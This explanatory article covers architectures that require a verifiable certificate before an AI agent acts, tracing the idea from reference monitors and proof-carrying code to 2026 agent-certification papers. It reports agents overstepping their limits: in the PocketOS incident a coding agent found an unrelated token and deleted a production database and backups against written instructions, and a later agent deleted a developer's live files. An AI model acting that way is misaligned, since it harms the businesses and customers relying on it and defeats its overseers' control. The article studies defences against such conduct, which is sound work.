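# Architectures that require a certificate before an AI agent may act

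## What does it mean to require a certificate before an agent acts?

Proposal-certification-execution is a way of building AI agents in which the language model can only propose actions. A separate component, the certifier, checks each proposal against a set of explicit rules. If the proposal satisfies them, the certifier issues a certificate, a record that applies only to that proposal and that other software can check. A third component, the executor, carries out an action only if it has a valid certificate. Three researchers at Columbia University named the pattern in May 2026, although most of its parts come from several decades of work in computer security. They intended it mainly for finance, but also for any field where a mistake can move money or expose records and where written rules already govern who may do what.

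A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a system in which the model also chooses actions that change something outside it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions such as "read this file", "send this email" or "transfer this sum". The model makes a tool call by writing the tool's name and filling in the details. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. This cycle often repeats dozens of times with nobody watching.

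Most useful tools need credentials. The usual kind is a token, a string of characters that a program attaches to its requests to prove that it may use an account. The service checks that the token is genuine and covers the operation, but not whether the operation makes sense at the time or whether anyone asked for it. For a long time this was good enough, because the request came from a person who had decided to send it or from a script that a person had written. An agent decides what to do as it runs, so it can do serious damage using only valid permissions.

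### The PocketOS deletion

That happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that it had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out.

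TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deletions. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and some rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) covers Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

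Railway's own account is the most useful one because it shows that the deletion involved no theft or break-in. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote for the company that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's interface ran it exactly as it would have run the same command from a deployment script. The token had account-wide access, the broadest level Railway offers. A person who deleted the same volume in the dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Chandler (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Such instructions influence what a model chooses to do, but they cannot stop a request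 once the model has chosen to make it.

Railway responded by delaying all deletions for 48 hours and promising to make clearer what each token allows. Both are sensible fixes, and neither involves a certificate. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the incident. But narrower tokens help only when the agent doesn't need to perform the dangerous operation. An agent that pays bills must be able to make payments, and no token setting can distinguish a payment the company owes from one a fraudster has requested. The company also can't count on reversing a transfer two days later.

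Similar accidents have continued. In September 2026, a coding agent clearing out a test folder followed links into a developer's live files and deleted 48,218 of those files, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone.

### Three roles and three answers

A few months before the PocketOS deletion, *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, pointed out that many organisations' systems assume somebody authorises an action before it runs, and that agents break this assumption by combining proposal and execution into a single step. In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) separate the two again. They argue that "generation is not permission", meaning that a model's ability to produce an action, even a sensible one, gives it no authority to carry the action out. They do not expect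 better models to solve this, because a stronger model makes fewer errors but may still find the right document in a place it had no right to look, or work out the correct payment before anyone has approved it.

Their design divides the work among three roles. The agent submits a proposal, which is a structured record of what it intends to do and the evidence, approvals and calculations that support the plan. Liu Yanglet and colleagues call this record a trace because it usually covers a sequence of steps. They argue, in part, that individually permitted steps can add up to something prohibited. A trace is "proposed" before execution and "realized" afterwards, when it describes what happened.

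The certifier, which they name the Permissibility Machine, reads the proposed trace against the policy, the explicit rules that decide what is permitted. In their notation, with τ for the trace and Π for the policy, the certifier M computes

M(τ, Π) ∈ {π, ⊥, Escalate}

where π is a certificate and ⊥ a rejection. A certificate means that the certifier found checkable evidence for everything the policy requires. A rejection means that some requirement failed. Escalation is for proposals that the certifier can neither certify nor reject, because evidence is missing or because the decision exceeds its authority, and it sends the matter to a stronger certifier or to a person. With only yes and no available, the certifier would have to guess in such cases or refuse all of them. The paper's illustration is a check for shell companies in which the ownership papers are too murky to support either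 answer.

The executor acts on τ only when the answer is π. Liu Yanglet and colleagues state this as a rule about the system's layout, in which the agent can reach the executor only through a successful certification. In practice, the executor therefore has to hold the credentials itself. In the PocketOS case, no certifier would have made a difference, because the agent could open a file that contained a working token.

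The agent's own word does not count as a certificate. In the paper's example, a trading agent proposes a trade and states that the trade is permissible because the agent certifies it. If that were enough, the agent could make any action executable by saying so, and the separation of roles would be lost. A high confidence score does not count either, because it is not evidence that a required approval exists. The agent may supply documents, tool logs or even a draft proof, but a separate mechanism has to check them. The checker can be a program that applies rules, a proof checker, an outside auditor or a human reviewer, and it need not run on a different machine. A certificate may include human approval but does not have to. The requirements vary with the stakes, and an action with no outside effect may need only a log entry.

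The framework consists of definitions and theorems, and the paper presents it as a minimal interface for thinking about the problem. It describes no working system and reports no experiments. Other researchers have begun to work out the details. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026) lists what existing authorisation schemes do not standardise, including a common certificate format and a fresh check against current conditions at the moment of use, and proposes making these compulsory for high-risk actions. It also notes a limit of the whole approach, which is that verifying a certificate establishes that the decision follows from the evidence supplied, not that the evidence is true.

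### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company illustrates the roles. Its agent pays suppliers' invoices under three rules. No payment may exceed 5,000 euros, no supplier may receive more than 20,000 euros in a day, and a person must approve any payment to a supplier whose bank account has changed.

Suppose an invoice for 4,200 euros comes in. The agent matches it to an order and proposes to pay the supplier that sum at the account printed on the invoice, with both documents attached. The certifier compares the amount with the limit. It finds that the supplier has already received 9,000 euros that day, so the new payment would bring the total to 13,200. It also compares the account number with the one on file. Everything is in order, so it issues a certificate for this payment. The executor, which alone has access to the company's bank account, then sends the money.

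The next invoice is for 7,300 euros, and the certifier rejects it. The one after that is for only 1,900 euros but gives a new account number, which could mean fraud or just that the supplier has switched banks. The certifier can't tell which from the file, so it escalates the invoice to an employee, who telephones the supplier. If the supplier confirms the new account, the employee adds an approval to the evidence, and the certifier can then issue a certificate.

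The bank would have accepted all three payments. The credentials were valid each time, as in the PocketOS case, and the company's rules depend on facts the bank cannot know.

### Filters, monitoring, logs and approved agents

Several other safeguards are easily confused with a certificate requirement. A filter on final outputs checks what an agent is about to tell its user and blocks prohibited text. In the invoice case, the final output is a statement that the agent has paid the invoice. That statement contains nothing to block, and the money has already left by the time the filter checks it. Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe an agent that correctly reports an improvement in a firm's gross margin, but does so by citing invented sources or comparing mismatched periods. A filter would pass the report because it is true, although the way the agent arrived at it would break any serious reporting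 policy.

Filters that inspect individual tool calls before they run are much closer to certifiers, but they usually differ in the burden of proof. Such a filter allows a call unless it detects something objectionable, while a certifier blocks the call until it has evidence on every point in the policy.

Monitoring differs from certification in the same way. A monitor observes the agent at work, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, and raises an alarm or steps in when something looks wrong. The agent carries on unless the monitor reacts, whereas a certifier blocks any action it has not approved, which security engineers call failing closed. If a supplier's account number has been changed, a monitor that misses the change lets the payment go out, but a certifier that cannot find the account on file stops it. Monitoring can also be too slow, since a deletion that takes nine seconds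 is over before anyone has read the alert. Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept a monitor's findings as evidence for a certificate and object only to treating the absence of an alarm as permission. The two categories overlap, since a monitor that holds every action until approving it, and leaves a checkable record of its grounds, is also a certifier.

Logs come too late to prevent an action, but they help people work out what happened. Crane used payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails during the hours he spent helping his customers piece their bookings together. A certifying system also produces a log, but it writes the first entry before the agent acts. The agent's proposal records what it intends to do and why, so reviewers can later compare the proposal with the realized trace. A reviewer who asks why the company paid an invoice can then find the evidence the certifier relied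 on and the version of the rules it applied.

The last confusion comes from the word "certificate", which several proposals use for a document about the agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a "Trust Certificate" that an agent must earn in simulated trials before a company deploys it. The certificate covers only that agent, expires after a set time, and lapses if anyone changes the agent's code or the underlying model. It requires, among other things, a completeness score of at least 0.95 for every applicable regulatory framework, and no agent in the pilot study met that requirement. The "behavior certificates" in *A2AS* (2025) are more like lists of permissions. They declare which tools and files an agent may use, and software enforces these limits while the agent runs.

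Documents like these differ from a certificate for an action roughly as a pilot's licence differs from clearance for take-off. They can also go out of date, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the concern that claims about an agent's future behaviour may do so the longer it operates. Even a current document doesn't settle whether a particular action should go ahead. An agent can pass every trial in the spring and then receive an invoice with a new account number in the autumn, and a person or a system still has to decide whether to make that payment.

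Putting a certifier in front of that decision has three drawbacks. First, each payment has to wait for its check. Second, the company now depends on the certifier, the executor and the supplier records all being right. Third, the certifier holds back some proper payments and has no effect on any that reach the bank by another route.

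## Where does the idea come from?

Most of the design is older than language models. The oldest part, the rule that no program may touch a protected resource without passing a check, comes from the US Air Force of the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers because separate machines cost too much. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to make this sharing safe. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a "malicious user" who was allowed to log in and write programs, and could use those programs to take over the operating system.

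### The reference monitor

The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between every program and everything the program might use. It relies on a table with users and programs down the side and files, devices and other programs across the top. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. When a program tries to open a file, the monitor looks up the matching cell and allows or blocks the attempt. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

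Anderson checked a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read from a disk, and the operating system did most of its work with that confinement switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system did not qualify as the checker either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break into it had also succeeded several times. Anderson doubted that such teams could show a system was safe, because one team's failure to break in does not prove that nobody can.

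The certifier and executor of an agent system together act as a reference monitor, and the same requirements apply to them. The PocketOS deletion was a failure of Anderson's second requirement, that every request be checked, because the agent's request reached the cloud provider without any check. But a reference monitor's table of permissions doesn't include reasons, so once it permits a program to write to a file, every write goes through, whatever the purpose.

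### Proof-carrying code

In the mid-1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to make an untrusted party prove that its code is safe. They were working on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine. Some applications run much faster if they can install small programs in the kernel, but a faulty or hostile program could corrupt everything. A digital signature shows only who supplied a program, and Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that people we trust also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Checking each memory access while the program runs is safer but slows it down.

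With proof-carrying code, the program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the kernel's safety policy. The kernel's designer first publishes this policy, which contains a set of logical rules, a precondition stating what the program may assume when it starts, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program is safe. The author runs the procedure, finds a proof of the resulting formula, and sends the proof with the program. The kernel then runs the same procedure on the code it receives and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula.

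This second run of the procedure protects the kernel against tampering. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula will almost certainly change too, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is still safe to run.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, work through a small example. The kernel keeps a table in which each user's entry consists of two eight-byte words, a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read both words but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. If *a* is the address of the entry, the precondition is, slightly simplified,

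Pre(a) = readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(a + 8))

The user's program adds one to the data if the tag allows it. The procedure goes through the program from the last instruction to the first. For each instruction that reads memory, it adds the condition that the address is readable. For each one that writes, it adds the condition that the address is writable, and at a branch it covers both possibilities. The result is

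for every a and every state of memory: Pre(a) → readable(a) ∧ readable(a + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(a + 8))

which follows at once from the precondition. If the author had left out the test of the tag, the formula would require the data word to be writable in every case. The precondition doesn't promise that, so nobody could prove it.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that inspect each packet arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Under their policy, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also had to leave certain registers alone and could jump only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish. They wrote four filters by hand for a 175 MHz workstation. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard network protocols.

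| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Once checked, the filters ran without further tests and were about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a widely used system that tested every step. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on checking after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the university's network.

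Finding the proofs took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking them, and at first the programmer had to help by supplying facts about arithmetic. Finding a proof takes longer because it requires a search. Many rules apply at each step, most of them don't lead to a proof, and no general method can tell which to choose. Loops make the search harder because the prover also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, and somebody has to think of one. A checker doesn't have to search, because each step of a finished proof gives the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on. It only has to confirm the steps in order. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of code.

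Proof-carrying code therefore makes Anderson's third requirement easier to meet. The prover can be large and unreliable, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. The kernel's owner still has to trust the checker, the procedure that produces the formula, and the policy. If the policy omits a rule, a harmful program can have a valid proof. Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and suggested that compilers should generate the proofs while translating the code.

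### Proving a right of access

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the same division of labour to deciding who may do what. Normally, a server receives a user's credentials and decides whether they are sufficient. The rules must then be written in a logic simple enough that a program can always reach an answer. Appel and Felten wanted a richer logic that would let organisations with different rules combine them, but no program can decide every question in such a logic. They therefore made the requester find the proof, so that the server only had to check it.

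In their example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob's server starts with three assumptions. Charlie is a reliable authority on whose key is whose, a certain key belongs to Charlie, and Alice controls the reading of this file. "Alice controls F" has an exact meaning, which is

(Alice says F) → F

Alice sends a request signed with her key, a statement signed by Charlie that the key is hers, and a proof. The proof first uses Charlie's signature to show that the key is Alice's. Since the request is signed with that key, Alice says "read the file". Since she controls the reading of the file, the server may let her read it. The proof is about 123 words long, and the part of the checker that must be correct has 1,540 lines.

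Appel and Felten also describe an arrangement very close to the one for agents, which already has a proposer, a certifier and an executor. Alice sends her proof to Bob, who checks it and signs a certificate. Doris, a disk controller too specialised to check proofs, acts on the certificate. Appel and Felten add that Bob should not sign statements that can become false, such as a statement of the current time. Agent systems have the same difficulty with drift, when the world changes between certification and execution.

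Two years later, Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2001) built a working version for web pages, described in *A Proof-Carrying Authorization System*. They replaced "authentication" with "authorization" in the name because the proof establishes a right of access rather than an identity. In their example, a professor puts exam answers online for students in one course to see after 8 p.m. When Alice's browser requests the page, the server returns a statement to prove. The browser collects the professor's rule from the server and a signed confirmation from the registrar that Alice is taking the course, then assembles the proof automatically.

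Anyone who copied this proof could use it to get in, so the server includes a random identifier in each statement it asks a browser to prove. This prevents others from using a stolen proof, but Alice can still reuse her own for as long as the server accepts the identifier. Reuse is harmless when she is only rereading a web page, but an agent that reused a payment certificate would pay the same invoice twice. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, which presents its decision records as an application of this older work, makes each permission valid for only one use.

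### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the designs so far, a failed check leads to a refusal, but an aircraft in flight still needs someone or something to fly it. Lui Sha addressed this problem in a 2001 paper on his Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. One is a complex controller that performs better but that nobody can fully verify, and the other is a simple, highly reliable controller. A switch lets the complex controller run while a safety check succeeds and hands over to the simple one when the check fails.

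For example, a system can sort a list with a fast, unproven program, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and fall back on a slow, proven program if the check fails. The final list is then always correct, however bad the fast program is. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo summarises the lesson as the need for a simple and reliable core. Building several different versions of a component may improve reliability or reduce it.

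Simplex requires no proof from the complex controller, which makes it suitable for software whose workings nobody understands. It also provides a safe fallback, which a plain rejection lacks. A rejected invoice can wait for an employee, but an agent that has moved half the records to a new database may leave a mess if it stops. A system for such tasks would need a fallback such as a tested procedure for restoring the old records.

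### Proofs before action in AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) credits Necula and takes proof-carrying code much further. It proposes that even AI systems nobody understands should have to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. Secure hardware would check the proofs before the actions were carried out. A DNA synthesizer would not run without a proof that its product was safe, and a drone would not take off without a safety proof. The approach is appealing because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the intelligence or motives of whoever produced it, since even a superintelligent system cannot prove something false.

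The hard part is stating what to prove. Necula and Lee needed only a description of a processor, but a proof that a molecule is harmless needs a description of the human body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, though either holds only relative to the world model.

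Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove an advanced system safe without an infeasible amount of computation. He added that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

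The last reply is the most convincing, although it supports modelling in general and does not show that a good enough model can be built. The second shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps in a form no human could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility in models that have to include human behaviour. Their arithmetic for the first reply shows how quickly uncertainty accumulates. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and 37 per cent over a thousand.

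Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's affiliation on the paper, has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme has £59 million in funding, and nine teams would develop methods for infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project concerns AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. In April 2025, its team had not yet developed the safety specifications or test problems. Two months later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design among the areas needing research,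 and described world models based on physical laws as still hard to build.

### From programs to traces

The schemes in the 2026 agent papers require much less. The rules in Liu Yanglet and colleagues' examples mostly concern approvals, limits and records, which a bank or company already keeps, so their certifier needs no model of the wider world. This avoids most of the objection about complexity, but it also means that a certificate does not guarantee results, and a company can make a fully certified payment to a supplier who never delivers.

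Anderson's monitor checks one access, Necula's kernel checks a program, and Appel and Felten's server checks one request. An agent often has no fixed program to check, because the model picks each tool call based on the result of the last one. Liu Yanglet and colleagues instead certify the agent's whole trace. To show why checking each step separately is not enough, they imagine a policy that permits five queries to a protected database within a certain time. Six queries can each be permissible on their own and still break the policy together. Similarly, a series of trades can each pass inspection but together expose a firm to too much risk.

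A reference monitor that kept count would also catch the sixth query, and existing theory covers which policies such monitors can enforce. With the trace, the certifier can do more than count. It can confirm that an approval came before a payment, or repeat a calculation from the original documents. *From Intent to Execution Grant* considers only one final action at a time and requires the decision to cover that action's exact details.

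A trace is easier to certify than a program in one respect. Necula's proofs had to cover everything a program might do with any input, but a trace is a single run, so nobody has to invent loop invariants. However, the certificate covers only that run, so an agent needs a new one for every trace, whereas Necula and Lee could check a packet filter once and then use it on any number of packets.

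## What must the agent hand over before it may act?

The agent must submit its proposal as a structured record. A certifier cannot compare the sentence "I'll settle the printer's invoice now" with a spending limit, because the sentence contains no amount or account number. The system's designer decides what the record must contain and whether it covers one tool call or a whole job.

### From a sentence to a checkable proposal

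Designers usually start with a fixed list of action types. Each type has named fields, and each field accepts only one kind of value. A payment might have fields for the supplier, the account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number, with the supplier chosen from the company's own list. Software can then check the payment against a limit without interpreting any prose.

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), an adapter translates every raw action into an "action envelope", a record with the same fields on every system. A common format is needed because the same action can look different on different systems. Publishing data outside a company, for example, is a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third, so a rule about tool calls would miss the other two. The envelope names the action and its goal, the agent, the system it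 runs on, the workflow it belongs to, who requested the action and who owns the policy. It also describes the boundary the action would cross: whether the destination is public, whether the account belongs to the company or to an individual, whether the data are sensitive, and whether anyone could undo the action.

Wang tested the design on 96 traces from running 24 scenarios on four kinds of system. The software had to allow each action, simulate it first, ask a person, or block it. It chose correctly every time, while a set of fixed rules was right in 56 cases. The scenarios are unpublished and follow the software's own categories, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform in other settings. The test without the boundary fields is more revealing. The software got only 84 right and sent 16 actions to a person instead of 28. In the cases it missed, the type of action alone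 did not show the risk.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* sets a stricter standard for a finished proposal. Its specification, EBL-Core, accepts only "one canonical, fully materialized candidate". "Fully materialized" means that every field that could affect the decision has one definite value. These fields are the actor, operation, target, parameters, declared effects and scope of authority. A plan does not qualify, nor does a payment whose recipient the agent will choose later.

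In the paper's example, a treasury department asks to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, to Alice, an approved recipient. "Up to 10,000" is a range, so the system first has to turn the request into one exact transfer, in this case 7,500 USDC from a named account, over a named network, with a fee of at most 25. Three pieces of evidence accompany it: confirmation that Alice is on the approved list, a snapshot of the account's balance, and a record of the approvals. The certifier gives each requirement one of five statuses (valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting), and only "valid" satisfies the requirement. The certifier may not fill in a missing value itself, so somebody has to supply it and submit a new proposal.

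"Canonical" means that there is only one way to write a given proposal. Two programs might list the fields in a different order, or write 7500 and 7,500.00 for the same sum. EBL-Core first converts the proposal *x* to a standard form and then computes a short fingerprint of that form, which in practice changes whenever the content does:

id(x) = Commit(Canon(x))

The evidence and the certificate refer to this identifier. If the agent replaces Alice with Bob after approval, the identifier changes and no longer matches the one approved. For the same reason, Liu Yanglet and colleagues recommend tying human approvals to a fingerprint of the trace. But the method protects only the fields in the standard form. If the designer forgot to include the network, two transfers that differ only in their network would have the same identifier.

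Evidence needs a fixed format too, or the agent could just assert that it has some. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a format for agents that answer questions about software, such as whether a patch will pass its tests. The agent files each claim in a numbered or named slot, and an ordinary program grades the support for it. A claim counts as "cited" if it refers to a file and line that exist. It counts as "witnessed" only if the program has run the code itself and recorded the result. He and colleagues point out that a citation can be genuine without supporting the claim. Likewise, an invoice certifier has to compare the attached order with the invoice, not just confirm that an order is attached.

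### How permitted payments reach a forbidden total

Even a complete and well-supported proposal may not give the certifier enough information to judge it. Suppose the invoice agent proposes five payments of 4,800 euros to the same supplier on the same day. The company allows up to 5,000 euros per payment, so a certifier that checks each payment alone passes all five. But the fifth payment raises the supplier's total for the day from 19,200 to 24,000 euros, which exceeds the daily limit of 20,000. The certifier cannot detect this from the fifth payment alone, because it differs from the first only in its invoice number.

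If P is the set of actions that are permissible on their own, and L is the set of sequences that the whole policy permits, then

a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅ ∈ P, but (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅) ∉ L

Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove the general point with the six database queries described earlier and with a share portfolio. In the portfolio, a single order may add at most 10 per cent to the fund's exposure to one sector, and the total exposure may not exceed 20 per cent. Three orders of 10 per cent each pass the first rule but together break the second, because they bring the total to 30 per cent. The proof establishes only that some policies can be broken by a sequence of individually permitted actions. The limit of 5,000 euros per payment is not one of them, because a sequence obeys it whenever each payment does.

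The certifier therefore needs information about the other payments, but a running total is enough, so the agent need not submit all five together.

### Calls, plans, traces and prefixes

Designers can choose among several units of certification:

| What the agent submits | What the certifier can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| One call, without history | The call obeys limits on single actions | Totals, order, or where the data came from |
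| A whole plan, with some values still open | Every possible run of the plan obeys the policy | Facts that emerge only during the work |
| A full trace, with every value filled in | This exact sequence obeys the policy | Anything about steps the agent cannot yet specify |
| A prefix: the steps so far and the next one | The next step is permissible after everything before it | Whether the agent will later do what it should |

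The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the main trade-off. Checking a complete plan lets the system reject or revise it before anything irreversible happens, but the agent must first produce the whole plan. Checking each action just before it runs works when the agent plans as it goes, but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated.

A plan can be a small program with branches and loops, such as "for each invoice, look up the account on file, pay if it matches, and otherwise ask an employee". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) converts such a plan into a finite set of states and the steps between them, labeled with the tool calls and the origin of the data. It then runs a model checker, a program that searches the possible paths for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns the offending path so that the agent can repair the plan. No tool has run by then,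 so there is nothing to undo. *Soteria* (2026) checks that every call meets the tool's own requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible run obeys the policy.

With the five payments, a plan check finds the problem before any money moves, whereas a step-by-step certifier lets the agent pay four invoices and blocks the fifth. This makes little difference for invoices, but step-by-step checking could stop an agent partway through moving records between databases, leaving half of them in each.

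A verifier can catch some planning errors without a model checker. The one in *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses a short checklist and rejects a plan if a step uses a value that the agent will obtain only later, if a required field is missing, or if a tool needs an authorisation that no earlier step provides. For example, it would reject a plan to pay a supplier before looking up the account number.

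The harder problem is that an agent often cannot specify later steps until it has the results of earlier ones. In *Sapien*, a policy engine developed largely at Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent does not know the recipient or the amount until it reads the list of transactions, so it cannot write a full trace in advance. EBL-Core would not accept a payment with those fields blank. A simple list of permitted tools would have to allow the agent to send any sum to anyone.

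Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose certifying long jobs one prefix at a time. Before each irreversible action, the agent submits the steps so far together with the next one, and the certifier authorises, rejects or escalates it. Every value is known by then. The refund agent first gets permission to read the transactions, reads them, and then proposes a payment with a specific recipient and amount.

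Sapien applies this idea to individual tool calls, but it permits or denies each call instead of issuing a portable certificate. Before the work starts, a language model that receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions writes a policy, which is a pattern of permitted call sequences. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in the past week's entries. Sapien runs a call only if adding it to the calls so far gives the beginning of a sequence that fits the pattern.

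Sometimes the request points to instructions elsewhere, as in "complete the items on my TODO list". The policy then contains a hole, which Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the list. This is stricter than permitting everything in advance, but anyone who can edit the list may be able to expand what the agent is allowed to do.

Tiffany and colleagues examined whether their policies would allow attacks by an agent fully controlled by an attacker. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents with tools, and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, tracking the sequence ruled out about twice as many attacks as lists of permitted tools did.

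No engine, however good, can enforce every policy by checking prefixes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must decide before each irreversible action and may never block a sequence the policy permits. Such a gate can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps, at a point where no later action could repair it. The daily limit meets this condition because the fifth payment breaks it immediately. But the gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

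A plan check can handle this rule by requiring a confirmation on every branch after a payment, provided the agent then follows the plan. Or the company can adopt a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as allowing no new payment until the agent has confirmed the previous one. The final payment could still go unconfirmed.

### What the certifier has to remember

Prefix certification works only with a reliable history. If the agent supplied the history itself, it could leave out two earlier payments and get the fifth one certified. The certifier therefore needs its own record, or at least one that the agent cannot alter. Liu Yanglet and colleagues call this record "proof memory". It starts in some state h₀, and each event e changes it:

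hₜ = Update(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

They add that a certifier can certify only what its memory can distinguish. If two histories leave the memory in the same state, the certifier must give the same answer to the next proposal, even if the policy permits the action after only one of them.

Rules vary widely in how much history they need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules that concern only the current call, rules that depend on earlier data, and rules that also depend on when something happened, such as when an approval expires. It puts rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class, because a record of calls and values is not enough to determine whether, for instance, an email fairly summarizes a document.

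The requirements for a company that pays invoices might look like this. The first three rules come from the earlier example, and the rest are new.

| Rule | What the certifier must store | Type of memory |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above 5,000 euros | Nothing from earlier steps | None |
| A person approves a payment to a changed account before it goes out | Whether that approval has arrived | A finite set of states |
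| No supplier receives more than 20,000 euros in a day | A total for each supplier and day | Counters |
| An approval for a subtask ends with that subtask | Which tasks are open inside which others | A stack |
| The account number must come from the supplier file | The source of every value | A provenance graph |
| Auditors can reconstruct each decision | Every certificate, its evidence and the version of the rules | An append-only ledger |

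The amount of memory the certifier needs can be calculated for simple rules. Liu Yanglet and colleagues measure capacity as the logarithm of the number of states the memory can reach. Under the daily limit, a supplier's total can be any whole number of cents from 0 to 20,000 euros, which gives 2,000,001 possible values, or about 21 bits. The certifier needs at least this much memory because, for any two different totals, some further series of payments would be permissible after the smaller total but would break the limit after the larger one.

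Ray analyses almost the same rule, a cap on transfers to each recipient per day. If the recipient has already received *spent* that day, the gate allows a further transfer *v* only when

spent + v ≤ c

where *c* is the cap. Memory that merely holds a fixed number of values, such as names or account numbers, cannot enforce this because it cannot count. The gate needs a counter for each recipient and day. It also needs a trusted clock, since an agent that dated its own payments could spread the five of them over a week on paper.

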